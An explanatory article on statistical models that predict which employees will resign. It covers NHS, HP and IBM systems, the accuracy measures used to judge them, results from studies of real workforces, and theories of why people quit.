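# Predicting Which Employees Will Leave: Where the Models Fall Short and Where Managers' Judgement Is Needed

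## What attrition prediction is and how employers use it

Attrition prediction uses statistical models to estimate which employees are likely to resign. Attrition here means voluntary turnover, which excludes dismissals and redundancies. The model gives each employee a risk score, which is the estimated chance that they will resign within a set period, such as the next six months. Many employers call this a "flight risk" score. They want it because replacing people costs money. NHS SBS, which supplies back-office services to Britain's National Health Service (NHS), puts the cost of replacing a fully trained nurse at up to £12,000.

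The Royal Berkshire NHS Foundation Trust, a hospital trust in southern England with about 7,500 staff, has one of the newest of these systems. The trust developed it with the University of Reading after winning a grant in January 2024, as one of six projects that shared £285,000 (University of Reading, *Collaborative Innovation Fund award winners*, 2024). The system won a prize at Britain's National AI Awards in June 2026. According to *Tool predicting NHS staff resignations scoops top AI prize* (University of Reading, 2026), it shows managers how likely a member of staff is to resign and which specific factors raise that person's risk. Previously, managers often learned of a problem only after the person had decided to leave.

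The announcement gives no figure for the tool's accuracy or for any change in resignations. A notice from the economics department, University of Reading (2026), mentions exceptionally high marks from the judges but has no performance results either. The prize is therefore weak evidence that the predictions are good, and weaker evidence that anyone stayed because of them. TechRadar's *A tool that can predict staff resignations at the NHS* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the tool would work on a larger scale or keep working over time.

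TechRadar also reports that people still make the decisions about staff. This is a form of human oversight, in which a person reviews an algorithm's output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. Laws in some places require it for certain decisions. A manager who has only a resignation score and a short list of factors may have little information to review the score with, even though oversight can seem almost automatic because the score has no effect until the manager acts on it.

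### From the personnel record to the manager's screen

The Reading announcements do not list the data used to produce the Royal Berkshire scores. NHS SBS, which supplies a similar system to Medway NHS Foundation Trust in Kent, has described the steps that system follows.

A model calculates each employee's score from a row in a personnel database. At Medway, most of the data come from the NHS Electronic Staff Record. A nurse's row holds her salary, time in her current role, travel distance to work and ward. It can also include signs of her personal circumstances, such as recorded stress or special leave. Commercial products may use a wider range of data. SHRM, the American association for human resources (HR) professionals, lists engagement, time since the last promotion, absence, changes in performance ratings and even LinkedIn activity among the usual inputs.

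The analysts then add a column to past records marking whether each person went on to resign. Medway's analysts used five years of data on staff and leavers. Hewlett-Packard, the American computer company, used two years of salaries, raises, job ratings and job rotations, according to INFORMS's *Predictive Analytics* (2013). From these records the software works out which combinations of facts were more common among leavers than among stayers, and it weights each factor accordingly. The analysts check the model against cases whose outcome they already know, then run it on current staff.

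An attrition model estimates the probability that an employee will leave within a given period. NHS SBS gives the example of a nurse with a 75% flight risk. If the scores are well calibrated, about 75 of every 100 nurses with that score will leave within the period, but the score doesn't indicate whether she will be one of them.

The Medway trust receives reports that identify people at increased risk of leaving, with suggestions for reducing that risk. The reports also list staff in hard-to-fill posts and wards with a high average score. Managers at Royal Berkshire get the factors behind each individual's score. Shixuan Wang, the Reading professor who worked on the model, says that it "shows managers why", but a factor is listed because people who shared it resigned more often in the past. "Four years in the same role" may explain why a nurse's score is high even if she is thinking of leaving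 for a reason that isn't recorded in any database.

The manager then decides whether to act and how. NHS SBS suggests one-to-one meetings, new or changed roles, flexible hours and help with financial wellbeing.

### Forecasting headcount, finding causes and flagging individuals

Employers put the same scores to three different uses, which need different things from the model.

Forecasting headcount is the least demanding use of attrition prediction. Suppose an employer has 1,000 staff, each with a 10% chance of leaving this year. Adding up those chances gives an expected 100 leavers. If the 10% is right and people decide independently of one another, the actual number will fall between about 81 and 119 in 19 years out of 20. The employer can plan recruitment without knowing who will leave, because errors about individuals largely cancel out. They stop cancelling out when something affects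 many people's decisions at once, such as a rival hospital opening nearby. The University of Leicester's *Artificial intelligence used to tackle Leicester's hospital staff turnover challenges* describes a model that forecasts at this level for the city's hospitals. It uses anonymised staff data to predict where the trust will need people, and its results can also inform the trust's personnel policies.

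An employer can also study the model itself to learn which factors are associated with leaving across its workforce. In SHRM's *How to Identify Your Company's Flight Risks*, the analytics consultant Scott Mondore describes this as finding the characteristics and attitudes "most strongly related" to voluntary exits. Hewlett-Packard's analysts found that promotion was associated with a lower risk of leaving across the company. Unexpectedly, in one team that handled salespeople's pay, employees with more promotions were more likely to quit unless they had also received a larger pay rise. A promotion with little extra money might lead people to look elsewhere, and a company could change its policy in response.

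An employer that acts on the factors a model identifies is acting on correlations. At Medway, the three most common primary factors were salary, length of service and age. An employer cannot change a nurse's age, and a link between low pay and leaving does not establish how many nurses would stay for a given raise. Employers hope to find causes, but the model gives them only possible causes that someone still has to test.

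Flagging individuals is the most demanding use of the data. The Royal Berkshire tool does this, as did the systems at Hewlett-Packard and IBM that made the idea famous. Errors that cancel out in a headcount forecast matter here. If the model flags a contented employee and misses a colleague who is about to resign, the forecast is still correct, but the manager speaks to the wrong person.

### Four measures and one invented workforce

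The earlier example of an employer with 1,000 staff can help in judging a system that flags individuals. If exactly 100 of them leave this year, the base rate is 10%. The base rate is the share of all employees who leave in the period, whatever the model predicts. In this example, the model correctly flags 60% of the leavers and wrongly flags 20% of the stayers.

| | Leave | Stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
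| Flagged | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of leavers the model flagged, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged employees who leave, here 60 out of 240, or 25%. A manager who works through the whole list will therefore talk to three people who were going to stay for every one who was going to leave. That is still better than picking names at random, where one in ten would be a leaver. Whether it is good enough depends on what the manager does next. A friendly chat with someone who was going to stay takes little time, but retention bonuses for all 180 such employees could cost a great deal.

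Overall accuracy, which companies like to announce, is the share of all predictions that are correct. The model is right about 60 leavers and 720 stayers, so its accuracy is 78%. When few employees leave, however, accuracy mostly reflects how rare leavers are. A model that predicted nobody would leave would be right about all 900 stayers and score 90%, but it would identify no leavers and be of no use to managers.

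Precision also depends on the base rate. If only 50 people leave, the same model, with the same 60% and 20%, flags 30 leavers and 190 stayers, and precision drops to about 14%. With 200 leavers, it would rise to about 43%. A supplier's precision figure from a workforce with high turnover will therefore not apply to a stable one, even if the model works equally well in both.

The last measure, AUC (area under the curve), avoids this problem. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen leaver above a randomly chosen stayer. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the invented workforce, the chance of drawing a flagged leaver and an unflagged stayer is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. In another 44% of pairs, both people are flagged or neither is. If the model can only guess between them, it gets half of those pairs right, which adds 0.22 and brings the AUC to 0.70. Because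 AUC compares one leaver with one stayer, it does not depend on how many of each there are. It also does not depend on the score at which the employer flags someone. Precision and recall do, because a lower threshold catches more leavers but usually produces more false alarms. A manager who wants to know how many of the people on a list will really leave needs precision, because AUC does not measure that.

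### Hewlett-Packard, IBM and the 95% claims

Hewlett-Packard piloted its scores in 2011, when two analysts in Bangalore, Gitali Halder and Anindya Dey, built a model covering the company's 330,000 or so employees. Eric Siegel, a consultant on predictive analytics, made the scheme public in a 2013 book and summarised it for INFORMS, a society of operations researchers. He reported that the 40% of employees with the highest scores included 75% of those who would quit, which is a recall of 75%. If one employee in ten left, precision would have been just under 19%, nearly twice the base rate. The model did better than chance, but most of the people on such a list would have stayed.

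There is weaker evidence that the scores reduced turnover. Turnover in a team of about 300, which had reached 20% in some regions, fell to 15%. CBS News' *Should you predict which employees will quit?* calls this a pilot-group result, and neither account mentions a similar team that went without the scores. Unusually high turnover often falls by itself. The $300 million sometimes quoted as the programme's benefit was the analysts' estimate of what a companywide rollout could save, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Siegel quotes in *HP Piloted Program to Predict Which Workers Would Quit*. Halder said that employees did not know about the model, and only a few senior managers saw the scores.

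IBM made a bolder claim but gave less detail. In 2019 its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said that the company could predict with 95% accuracy which employees were likely to leave in the next six months. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reported that the system used thousands of factors, including job tenure, recent promotions and pay compared with that of peers, and prompted managers to act. Diane Gherson, the head of human resources, described a software engineer who had seen three former classmates promoted faster than she was. Her manager did not know that she was making the comparison. The system flagged her, and she stayed after receiving mentoring and more demanding assignments. This is a single case, so it cannot show how often a model picks up something that a manager has missed. IBM urged managers to intervene when the flagged employees had scarce skills, but not necessarily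 when they were low performers.

IBM said little about how the technology worked (BenefitsPRO, 2019), and the coverage of Rometty's 95% claim includes no definition of accuracy, precision or recall figures, base rate or description of the test. If 5% of IBM's staff resigned in a typical six months, predicting that nobody would leave would also have been 95% accurate. Brian Kropp of the research firm Gartner, which counted IBM as a client, said at the time that the real accuracy of such systems was "still somewhat unknown", though he thought they were better than a manager's guess.

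NHS SBS also reports 95% accuracy at Medway, "over a given period", but doesn't give the length of the period. Annual turnover among Medway's nurses was 14%. Over a full year, predicting that no nurse would leave would be right 86% of the time, so 95% would be a clear improvement. Over three months, only about 3.5% of nurses would leave, so the same prediction would be right 96.5% of the time, more often than the model. Both the IBM and the Medway systems may be very good, but outsiders can't tell from the published 95% figure. For measured accuracy, they have to rely on published studies of real staff.

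### How many employers use these tools

The best recent figure comes from HR.com's *State of People Analytics 2025-26* (2025), a survey of 201 HR professionals, most of them in the United States, between August and October 2025. Of these, 17% said that their organisation used AI to predict workforce outcomes such as attrition, performance or risk. The share using AI to predict resignations must be somewhat lower, because the category also includes other outcomes. But some employers with older statistical models might not call them AI, so the figure might leave them out. The sample is also small, and even if it were random, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way.

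In response to a broader question in the same survey, a higher share (37%) said that their HR staff often or always used analytics to forecast talent needs or risks, such as attrition and hiring gaps. The share was 41% among organisations with 1,000 or more employees and 23% among those with fewer than 100. The question also covers headcount planning on a spreadsheet, so the result doesn't show how many employers score individual employees.

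Much larger figures are available for the broader use of software to manage workers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* found that 90% of managers in the United States worked for firms with at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The 15 uses it covered did not include predicting who will quit. Desmarais (2025), writing for Euronews, reports a study for the European Commission in which a quarter of Europe's workplaces automated decisions that managers used to make. That figure also covers far more than resignations.

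SHRM's *The State of AI in HR 2026* found that 39% of organisations use AI in HR, rising to 60% among those with at least 5,000 employees. Recruiting was by far the most common use. In its guide for employers, SHRM reports that 1% of HR professionals use AI to flag people at risk of burnout, a task similar to attrition prediction. Scoring individual employees on their risk of resigning therefore seems to be a minority practice, probably more common in large organisations, which have the data and the analysts. Few of these employers are likely to know whether it works for them, since 56% of HR professionals in SHRM's survey said they did not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

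## How the models are built and how accurate they are on real staff

An analyst who builds an attrition model first decides who counts as a leaver, how far ahead to predict, and which facts about each person to use. A published accuracy figure means little to a reader who doesn't know these choices.

### Choosing the outcome and the inputs

Heidemann, Hülter and Tekieli (2024), in *Machine learning with real-world HR data*, studied a German federal agency with about 20,000 staff. Each row of their data describes one employee in one month and records whether that person left voluntarily within the next six months. They chose six months to give an employer time to respond. Hess (2025), in *A Comparison of Modern Machine Learning Methods for Applied Attrition Modeling*, needed a shorter period for an American contact centre. Staff there often stop turning up without notice, so the company can't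 be sure who left in April until May has begun. Hess therefore used April's data to predict departures in June.

Hess counted only voluntary departures. Milsom, Zasada and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Applied to NHS Electronic Staff Records*, used a broader definition at Ashford and St Peter's, a hospital trust just outside London. They excluded redundancies, deaths and junior doctors on rotation, but counted everyone else who left the trust within 12 months. That seems to include retirements, and it is not hard to predict that a 66-year-old will leave within the year.

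Old records also reflect what the employer was doing at the time. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) covers 8,119 job applications at three firms that joined an AI hiring platform, and the outcome is whether the new employee had left after 90 days. The researchers chose applications from before the firms used the platform's screening tools, because the tools would have influenced who got a job. An employer that already acts on risk scores no longer has a sample unaffected by them. If a manager persuades a flagged nurse to stay, the prediction looks like a false alarm in the records. Milsom and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for some of their model's errors.

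Most of the inputs are data that a personnel department already holds. The German agency's 27 inputs included age, number of children, commuting distance, sickness days, tenure, salary and pay rises over one and five years. The researchers added staff satisfaction, the national unemployment rate and Covid case numbers. The NHS model had ten inputs, including the line manager's years in post and days of management training. Hess also had monthly satisfaction surveys, but 42% to 58% of the survey data was missing between April and October. Hess estimated each missing answer by averaging the answers of the five most similar employees.

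A model must use only information the employer had at the time of the prediction. Analysts can break this rule without noticing, because personnel records can change after someone leaves. *Predicting employee attrition and explaining its determinants* (Manafi Varkiani, Pattarin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a large Italian financial company that deletes a person's education level and number of children when they leave. The researchers dropped both columns, along with three assessment measures that were mostly blank for leavers. With those columns included, the model could have identified leavers by the missing values.

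### From a row of data to a risk score

The simplest common method is logistic regression. It multiplies each fact about an employee by a weight, adds the results to a starting value, and converts the total, z, into a probability, p:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x's are the facts, the b's are the starting value and the weights, and e is about 2.718. The software chooses the weights that make the pattern of departures in the past records most probable.

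Suppose a hospital uses the formula z = −2 − 0.15 × years of service + 0.04 × commute in kilometres + 0.5 if the person had no pay rise last year. For a nurse with two years' service, a 20-kilometre commute and no rise, z is −2 − 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.5, or −1. Her risk score, 1 / (1 + e^−z), is 27%. A colleague with the same service and commute who did get a rise has a z of −1.5 and a score of 18%. The weight of 0.5 means that going without a rise multiplies anyone's odds of leaving (the chance of leaving divided by the chance of staying) by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The method's main attraction is that anyone can check this arithmetic.

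In this formula every extra kilometre adds the same amount to z, but in the German agency the estimated chance of leaving rose with commuting distance up to about 15 kilometres and then slowly fell. The estimated chance also declined with age among men and rose with age among women, which one HR manager put down to the agency's efforts to keep young mothers. An analyst can add terms for such patterns by hand, but has to think of the patterns first.

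Decision trees pick up these patterns without that help. A tree splits staff with yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone has under two years' service and then whether they live more than 15 kilometres away. A person's score is the share of leavers in the group they end up in. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data, so analysts combine hundreds of trees into an ensemble. A random forest grows each tree on a different random sample of the records and averages the results. Gradient boosting (XGBoost is a popular version) adds trees one at a time and fits each new one to the errors that remain.

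At the German agency, the random forest, a tree ensemble, had a recall of 54% and an AUC of 0.87, against 9% and 0.77 for the standard regression model, although the few cases that the regression flagged were slightly more likely to be leavers. Hess also favoured tree ensembles, but on weaker evidence. The four regression methods in that comparison had average AUCs between 0.25 and 0.35, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Scores that are so consistently wrong would be useful if reversed, so the most likely explanation is that the code reversed them somewhere. Correcting this would raise the lowest average AUC from 0.25 to 0.75, which is higher than XGBoost's 0.68.

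A survival model estimates when people leave, as well as whether they do. Its basic quantity is the hazard, the chance that someone who is still employed will leave in the next month or year. This lets the analyst use current staff without treating them as permanent: a person hired eight months ago counts as eight months of staying and nothing more. Choi and Milone (2026), in *Human Capital in Context*, fitted a hazard to the careers of 101 million workers at 8.4 million firms. Their formula has the same shape as logistic regression:

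hazard = σ(b(t) + β × match)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), b(t) is a baseline that changes with years in the job, and "match" is a score for how well the worker suits the firm. A neural network calculates the match from the worker's career and a description of the firm. The estimate of β is −6.49, so a worker whose match is 0.1 higher has 48% lower odds of leaving in a given year (e^(−0.649) ≈ 0.52).

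Time in the job accounted for much of the model's accuracy. On workers outside the training data, a baseline using only tenure had an AUC of 0.695. Adding the match score raised this to 0.764, and a conventional model with match, tenure, calendar year and other observable facts reached 0.778. A supplier's model with an AUC of 0.70 may therefore add little to the fact that new staff leave more often. Choi and Milone measured separations in general, so their figures don't apply to resignations alone.

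### Calibration and the threshold

A model can rank people fairly well and still be badly calibrated, with scores far from the share of people who actually leave. Calibration can be checked using Hess's results for XGBoost, the best of the seven methods at finding leavers. The results cover 2,025 predictions, and the person left in 227 of these cases.

| Score needed for a flag | Flagged | Of whom left | Precision | Recall |
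|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 459 | 96 | 21% | 42% |
| 35% | 231 | 57 | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 164 | 43 | 26% | 19% |
| 90% | 52 | 9 | 17% | 4% |

Of the 52 people with scores of 90% or more, nine left. A manager who took those scores literally would have expected at least 46 to leave. They left slightly less often than the flagged group as a whole, though with only 52 people the difference could be due to chance.

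Part of the trouble probably comes from a routine step in training. Leavers are rare, so a model trained to minimise total errors can do well by predicting that everyone will stay. Hess therefore used a technique that generates artificial leavers to make the two groups closer in size. If half of the training cases are leavers, the scores fit a workforce in which half the staff leave. An analyst can correct them by multiplying the odds by the real ratio of leavers to stayers. At this contact centre, about 11% left, so the ratio is about 0.126. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become about 1.1 to 1, or a score of 53%. That is still three times too high, so rebalancing can't be the whole explanation. Before managers see any percentages, someone needs to compare the scores with what happened to staff outside the training data.

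The choice of threshold also depends on what the employer wants. Hess suggests 35% for workforce planning. At that setting the model flagged 231 people, almost exactly the number who left, but 174 of those flagged stayed.

### Testing on later data

Analysts have to test a model on records they did not use to fit it, and they usually set aside a random fifth for this. A random split makes prediction easier than it will be in use, because the training and test records come from the same years, with the same pay freezes and the same rival employers hiring. If each person has several records, the same employee can also appear in both sets.

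Testing a model on a later period than the one it was trained on is closer to what an employer needs. Heidemann and colleagues fitted their models to 24 months of records from a period ending in June 2020 and tested them on July to December 2020. Liu and Ge (2025), in *Employee Turnover Prediction*, used public career profiles of 87,070 people in American information technology. They trained their model on departures in the first half of 2015, adjusted it on the second half, and tested it on the first half of 2016.

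Even a test on people who were not in the model's training data can mislead if the outcome is badly defined. *WELD* (Sun, 2026) gives an example from a Chinese technology company, where four ceiling cameras recorded a research team for 30 months. Software gave each face a probability for each of seven emotions. EU law largely bans this use of AI at work. Sun used the readings from each person's first 30 active days to try to predict which of 27 people would leave. Sun counted 14 of them as departed because the cameras had not recorded them during the last 90 days of the study.

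The best of three models had an AUC of 0.786. Sun then treated the task as a survival problem and measured the concordance index, which is similar to an AUC but for timing. It is the share of pairs of people in which the one who left sooner had the higher score. The result was 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A yes-or-no outcome ignores how long each person was observed. Someone who joined the team at the start could have left at any time in two and a half years, while someone who joined near the end had only a few months. Anything that differs between early and late joiners can therefore look like a sign of leaving. Sun attributes the high AUC to such differences, tied to how long people had been in the data, rather than to emotions that precede a departure. An equipment upgrade in the summer of 2023 may have created one such difference, because it changed the emotion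 readings.

Sun also switched to a simpler type of model for the survival test, which may explain part of the drop but probably not all of it, since plain logistic regression had reached an AUC of 0.747. The small sample is a bigger concern. With 14 leavers and 13 stayers, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.96 around the AUC of 0.786. In an earlier trial, Sun had obtained an AUC of 0.99 and traced it to readings from the days just before people left. Both the 0.786 and the 0.99 were artefacts, so neither would have justified buying a system.

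### Why artificial staff are easier to predict

Many published accuracy figures come from tests on fictional employees. IBM's data scientists invented the staff in the best-known attrition dataset, which the company made public. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) describes its fields, such as education and satisfaction with the working environment, and its intended exercises, such as "a breakdown of distance from home by job role and attrition". The dataset is reasonable for practice, but anyone who finds that a long commute predicts leaving in it has only recovered a pattern that its creators put there, deliberately or not. The data don't reflect real events that lead people to leave or stay, such as a parent falling ill or a rival's job offer falling through.

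Simulated data can mislead analysts about which method to use. Heidemann and colleagues point to two earlier studies on simulated data in which complex models did hardly better than simple, readable ones, but the difference was large on the German agency's real records. Hess notes that computer scientists have written more than 50 papers on attrition prediction in 20 years, and lists reliance on simulated data among the papers' main limitations.

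Public datasets can also have an unrealistic proportion of leavers. *Integrating SAINT with Tree-Based Models* (Derrazi and Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami, 2026) used a public set of 74,498 employee records with no missing values, in which 47.5% of employees leave. Its best model had an AUC of 0.85, a precision of 75% and a recall of 74%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 23% of stayers. In a workforce where 11% leave, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 29%. Where 1% leave, as happened over six months at the German agency, precision would be about 3%. Both estimates assume that the model works equally well on real people with incomplete records.

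### Results from real workforces

The studies of real staff differ too much for a league table, but they can be set side by side.

| Study | Staff and period | Base rate | AUC | Precision | Recall | Later test data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidemann and colleagues | About 20,000 at a German agency, 2018–2020 | 1% in six months | 0.87 | 18% | 54% | Yes |
| Milsom and colleagues | 8,753 at an NHS trust, 2018–2024 | 11% a year | 0.65 | About 19%* | 50% | No |
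| Manafi Varkiani and colleagues | 5,767 records at an Italian financial company, 2012–2019 | 5.4% of records | 0.999 | About 50%* | 100%* | No |
| Hess | Up to 1,000 a month at a US contact centre, 2023 | 11% a month | 0.68 | 28% | 21% | No |
| Liu and Ge | 82,862 US technology workers, tested on early 2016 | 7% in six months | 0.70 | 64% of the top 100 | 1% | Yes |

*Calculated from other figures that the researchers report.

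The German result is the best evidence in favour of the models, because so few employees left and the model was tested on data from a later period than its training data. Each row is one employee in one month, so the same leaver can appear several times, and the figures here are therefore monthly averages. In a typical month of the test, about 185 of about 19,000 staff left within the next six months. The random forest flagged about 570 people, of whom about 100 left. Nearly five in every six flagged people stayed, but a flagged person was still about 18 times as likely to leave as the average employee. The model's overall accuracy was 97%, lower than the 99% it would have scored by flagging nobody.

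The NHS trust's model was much weaker. For every 1,000 staff, it would flag about 295, of whom 55 would leave, and it would miss another 55 leavers. Its accuracy was 70%, compared with 89% for simply predicting that everyone would stay. The random split, if anything, made the test easier. The weak result matters for the hospital systems described earlier because Medway's scores come mostly from the same Electronic Staff Record. A supplier may have more inputs or a better method, but it needs to show this with more than an accuracy figure. Milsom and colleagues conclude that their model "would not be suitable for individual staff member predictions". When a reviewer raised its modest performance, they replied that "we do not claim predictive capabilities for our work".

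The Italian company's AUC of 99.9% is the highest of all and deserves the least confidence. The records of people who stayed date from January 2012 to June 2019, while the records of people who resigned begin in 2019. Salaries, bonuses and job titles change over seven years, so a model could separate the groups partly by using differences between the periods. A random split leaves those differences in both the training and the test data. The 99.9% came from a random forest, while the other methods the researchers tried had AUCs of 82% to 87%. A gap that large is a reason to check for data leakage before trusting the result.

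For that study, the researchers also report a sensitivity of 94.4%, a specificity of 100% and an accuracy of 94.7%. Sensitivity would normally be the share of leavers the model caught. But with only 5.4% leavers, the three figures are consistent only if 94.4% is the share of stayers it identified correctly. The model would then have caught every leaver and wrongly flagged 5.6% of stayers. Because stayers are so numerous, about half of the people it flagged would have stayed.

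Liu and Ge's results show that a model with a modest AUC can still be useful. Their model's AUC was 0.70, in line with the contact centre's. Of the 100 people with the highest scores, 64 changed employer within six months, compared with only 7% of the whole group. Over 12 months the figure was 89 out of 100. AUC averages over everyone, including the many people in the middle whom the model can hardly tell apart, while a recruiter or manager may care only about the top of the list.

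The list is precise but very short, and those 64 people were only about 1% of all the leavers. One hundred names out of 82,862 is roughly one in 830, so a company of 1,000 staff would have a list of one person. Liu and Ge also counted only moves from one employer to another, so someone who gave up work altogether to look after a relative would not have appeared as a leaver.

### What an explanation of a score explains

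Analysts cannot read a random forest of several hundred trees the way they read a regression formula, so they use post-hoc explanations, which they calculate after the model has produced its score. The most common is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It takes the difference between one person's score and the average score, and divides it among the inputs using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings.

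SHAP divides the gap between an employee's score and the workforce average among the model's inputs. In an invented example, the average score is 10%, and an employee with a long commute and short service scores 30%. The model's average score is 14% when it has only her commute and 18% when it has only her length of service. If the commute is added first, it contributes 4 points and short service contributes the other 16. If service is added first, it contributes 8 points and the commute contributes 12. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 8 of the 20 points to the commute and 12 to short service. With 27 inputs there are far too many orders to try, so the software approximates.

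The result shows which facts affected the model's score, but not why an employee leaves. It can still help an analyst catch a leak or an absurd rule. In the Italian study, for example, retention payments, which the company gives people for staying, were associated with higher risk scores. Manafi Varkiani and colleagues suggest that the company offered the payments to people it already thought were likely to leave, which is a more sensible explanation than the payments driving people out. The records also kept showing a payment after it had expired, which is often when people left.

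The researchers are less careful with inputs that point the expected way. They found that higher salaries and performance premiums went with lower risk scores, and they suggest raising both for an employee the company wants to keep. But the company pays the premium to people who meet their targets, and those people may already have been doing well and content. SHAP treats a retention payment and a premium the same way. Only someone who knows how the company awards them can tell that the retention payment is a misleading signal and that the premium may be one too. Pay may well matter to this employee, but the model can't show that it does.

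Some inputs clearly don't cause people to leave, even though they help predict it. At the contact centre, people who had completed fewer satisfaction surveys were more likely to leave, but making everyone complete them probably wouldn't keep more staff. The link may be partly because newer staff had received fewer surveys, and partly because people who have given up on a job don't fill them in.

Heidemann and colleagues used SHAP to explain the model's score for an employee on 27% of full-time hours who had not worked at all in the previous month. The absence raised the score, and the employee did leave. The reason for the absence was unknown, so a manager given this explanation would still have had to find out why the employee was absent. The researchers also warn that such explanations can be unstable and misleading, and advise caution in using them to justify decisions about individuals.

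Explanations are more useful across a whole workforce, because they show patterns an employer can investigate. At the NHS trust, the chance of leaving rose noticeably after eight days of sickness absence in a year, but the trust didn't begin formal sickness management until ten. Doctors left more often when their department had many vacant posts, while the rate for nurses hardly varied with vacancies. These patterns don't prove that earlier support or faster recruitment would stop people leaving, but a trust could try both and measure the results.

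Milsom and colleagues also say they do not mean to suggest that machine learning can predict individuals' reasons for leaving. They compare their model with car insurance, where an insurer can know which drivers carry more risk without knowing who will crash. A reviewer objected that an insurer charges riskier drivers more, whereas an employer is trying to keep the person, and the researchers accepted that the comparison was imperfect. They add that some staff leave for reasons an organisation's data cannot capture, such as "sudden changes in personal circumstances".

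## How life events lead people to quit

Milsom and colleagues named sudden changes in personal circumstances as a gap in hospital data. Theories of turnover have included such changes since the 1990s. Until then, most researchers thought people resigned because they grew unhappy, looked for something better and found it. Thomas Lee and Terence Mitchell, two management professors at the University of Washington, thought this explained only some departures. *An Alternative Approach* (Lee and Mitchell, 1994) described four paths out of a job, three of which begin with a particular event. This theory is known as the unfolding model.

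### The unfolding model

In this model, a shock is an event that makes someone start thinking about leaving. It can be good or bad, expected or unexpected, and happen at work or outside it. Examples include a missed promotion, an unexpected job offer, a partner's transfer, an adoption and a death in the family. A script is a plan the person already has for such an event. Image violation is a clash between the job and the person's values, goals or plans for reaching those goals. The term comes from image theory, a psychological account of decision-making in which people often reject an option because it doesn't fit their picture of how life should go, without weighing its advantages and disadvantages.

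The fourth path has two versions, so there are five paths in all. The table shows the rules that Morrell, Loan-Clarke and colleagues used in *Mapping the decision to quit* to sort nurses who had left Britain's NHS.

| Path | Does a shock start it? | What happens next | Does the person search or weigh up alternatives? | Is there a job offer, or a likely one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | The person follows a script | No | No |
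| 2 | Yes | Image violation | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Image violation, then dissatisfaction | Yes | Yes |
| 4a | No | Gradual image violation and dissatisfaction | No | No |
| 4b | No | Gradual image violation and dissatisfaction | Yes | Yes |

University of Washington Magazine's *2 UW professors changed the way we look at workplace turnover* describes a real case of path 1. A large bank kept losing new staff after a few months. Lee and Mitchell found that these people had arrived planning to finish the three-month training programme, collect the $2,000 bonus and quit. The shock was the end of the training, even though everyone knew the date in advance.

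A hypothetical office manager illustrates path 2. She likes her job and isn't looking for another. Then her father, who lives three hours away, has a stroke and can no longer live alone. Looking after him matters more to her than her career, and three weeks later she resigns with no job to go to. A month earlier she would have given her employer top marks in a satisfaction survey, and she may still think well of it. The stroke is the shock, and the job now conflicts with her values. If she had decided years ago to stop work when her father needed her, the same resignation would belong to path 1, because she would be following a script.

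The IBM engineer saw three former classmates promoted faster than she was. The comparison unsettled her, even though nothing about her own job had changed. If she had then looked for other jobs, received an offer and taken it, she would have followed Path 3 exactly.

No single event starts the last two paths. A shop assistant who gets more and more fed up over a year of late changes to the rota, then resigns with no other job lined up, is on path 4a. A colleague with the same complaint who applies elsewhere and waits for an offer before resigning is on path 4b, the only path the older theory of turnover describes.

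The office manager's departure is the hardest of these to predict. Surveys and managers have some time to detect dissatisfaction that builds over a year, but her reason for leaving arose less than a month before she left.

### Job embeddedness

A shock doesn't always lead to a resignation, and Lee and Mitchell went on to study what keeps people in their jobs, which they called job embeddedness. It has three parts: how well the job and the community suit the person (fit), how many ties the person has to people and activities there (links), and what the person would give up by leaving (sacrifice). Mitchell once tried to recruit a professor who agreed that the new post was perfect for him but turned it down because his son was about to start the last year of high school and three of his doctoral students were close to finishing.

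*Integrating the Unfolding Model and Job Embeddedness Model* (Holtom and Inderrieden, 2006) argues that embeddedness also makes shocks less likely to lead people to quit. Someone with a trusted mentor can talk the event through, and someone with flexible hours may be able to adapt without leaving. In the study's data, people who stayed had the highest average embeddedness, followed by those who left after a shock, and then those who left without one. This is the order one would expect if it takes a shock to make a highly embedded employee leave.

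The differences were small, however. An employee one standard deviation more embedded than another had about 28% lower odds of leaving, and embeddedness accounted for less than 3% of the variation in who left. The measure also treats family ties as a reason to stay, counting marriage and children as links to the community, but a tie to a father three hours away can lead someone to quit.

### How many departures begin with a personal event

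Holtom and Inderrieden used a survey of people who had registered in 1990 and 1991 for the entrance test to American business schools. They studied 1,898 respondents who had gone on to business school and had full-time jobs in 1994. By 1998, 819 of them had left their employers voluntarily. Four judges read each leaver's short answer about the main reason for leaving and decided whether a shock had started the process.

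The judges found a shock for 475 of the leavers (58%). They classed 318 of these shocks as organisational and 157 as personal. Personal shocks therefore prompted about 19% of all the voluntary departures.

"Personal" here covers much more than family hardship. Marriage, a new baby and a partner's relocation all counted as personal. The judges worked from one or two sentences and followed fixed rules where the answer was vague. They assumed the reason was personal if someone had left for an "opportunity to" do something, and they always counted starting a business as a shock. They rated 76% of all 475 shocks, at work and outside it, as positive and 77 as negative. Even if all 77 had been personal, they would account for 9% of leavers.

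The 19% could also be too low for other workforces. The participants were management graduates with an average age of 35, so most of their parents were probably still in good health. Each gave only one main reason, so someone who left for a better-paid job near a sick mother might have mentioned only the job. The departures also took place in the 1990s.

Other counts suggest a similar or somewhat lower share. In *Pushed, Pulled, and Jolted*, Klotz describes a study of about 200 people who had left accounting firms, in which 20% of the shocks came from personal life. If 70% of these people left after a shock, as Holtom and Inderrieden report for what appears to be the same study, personal events led to about 14% of the departures.

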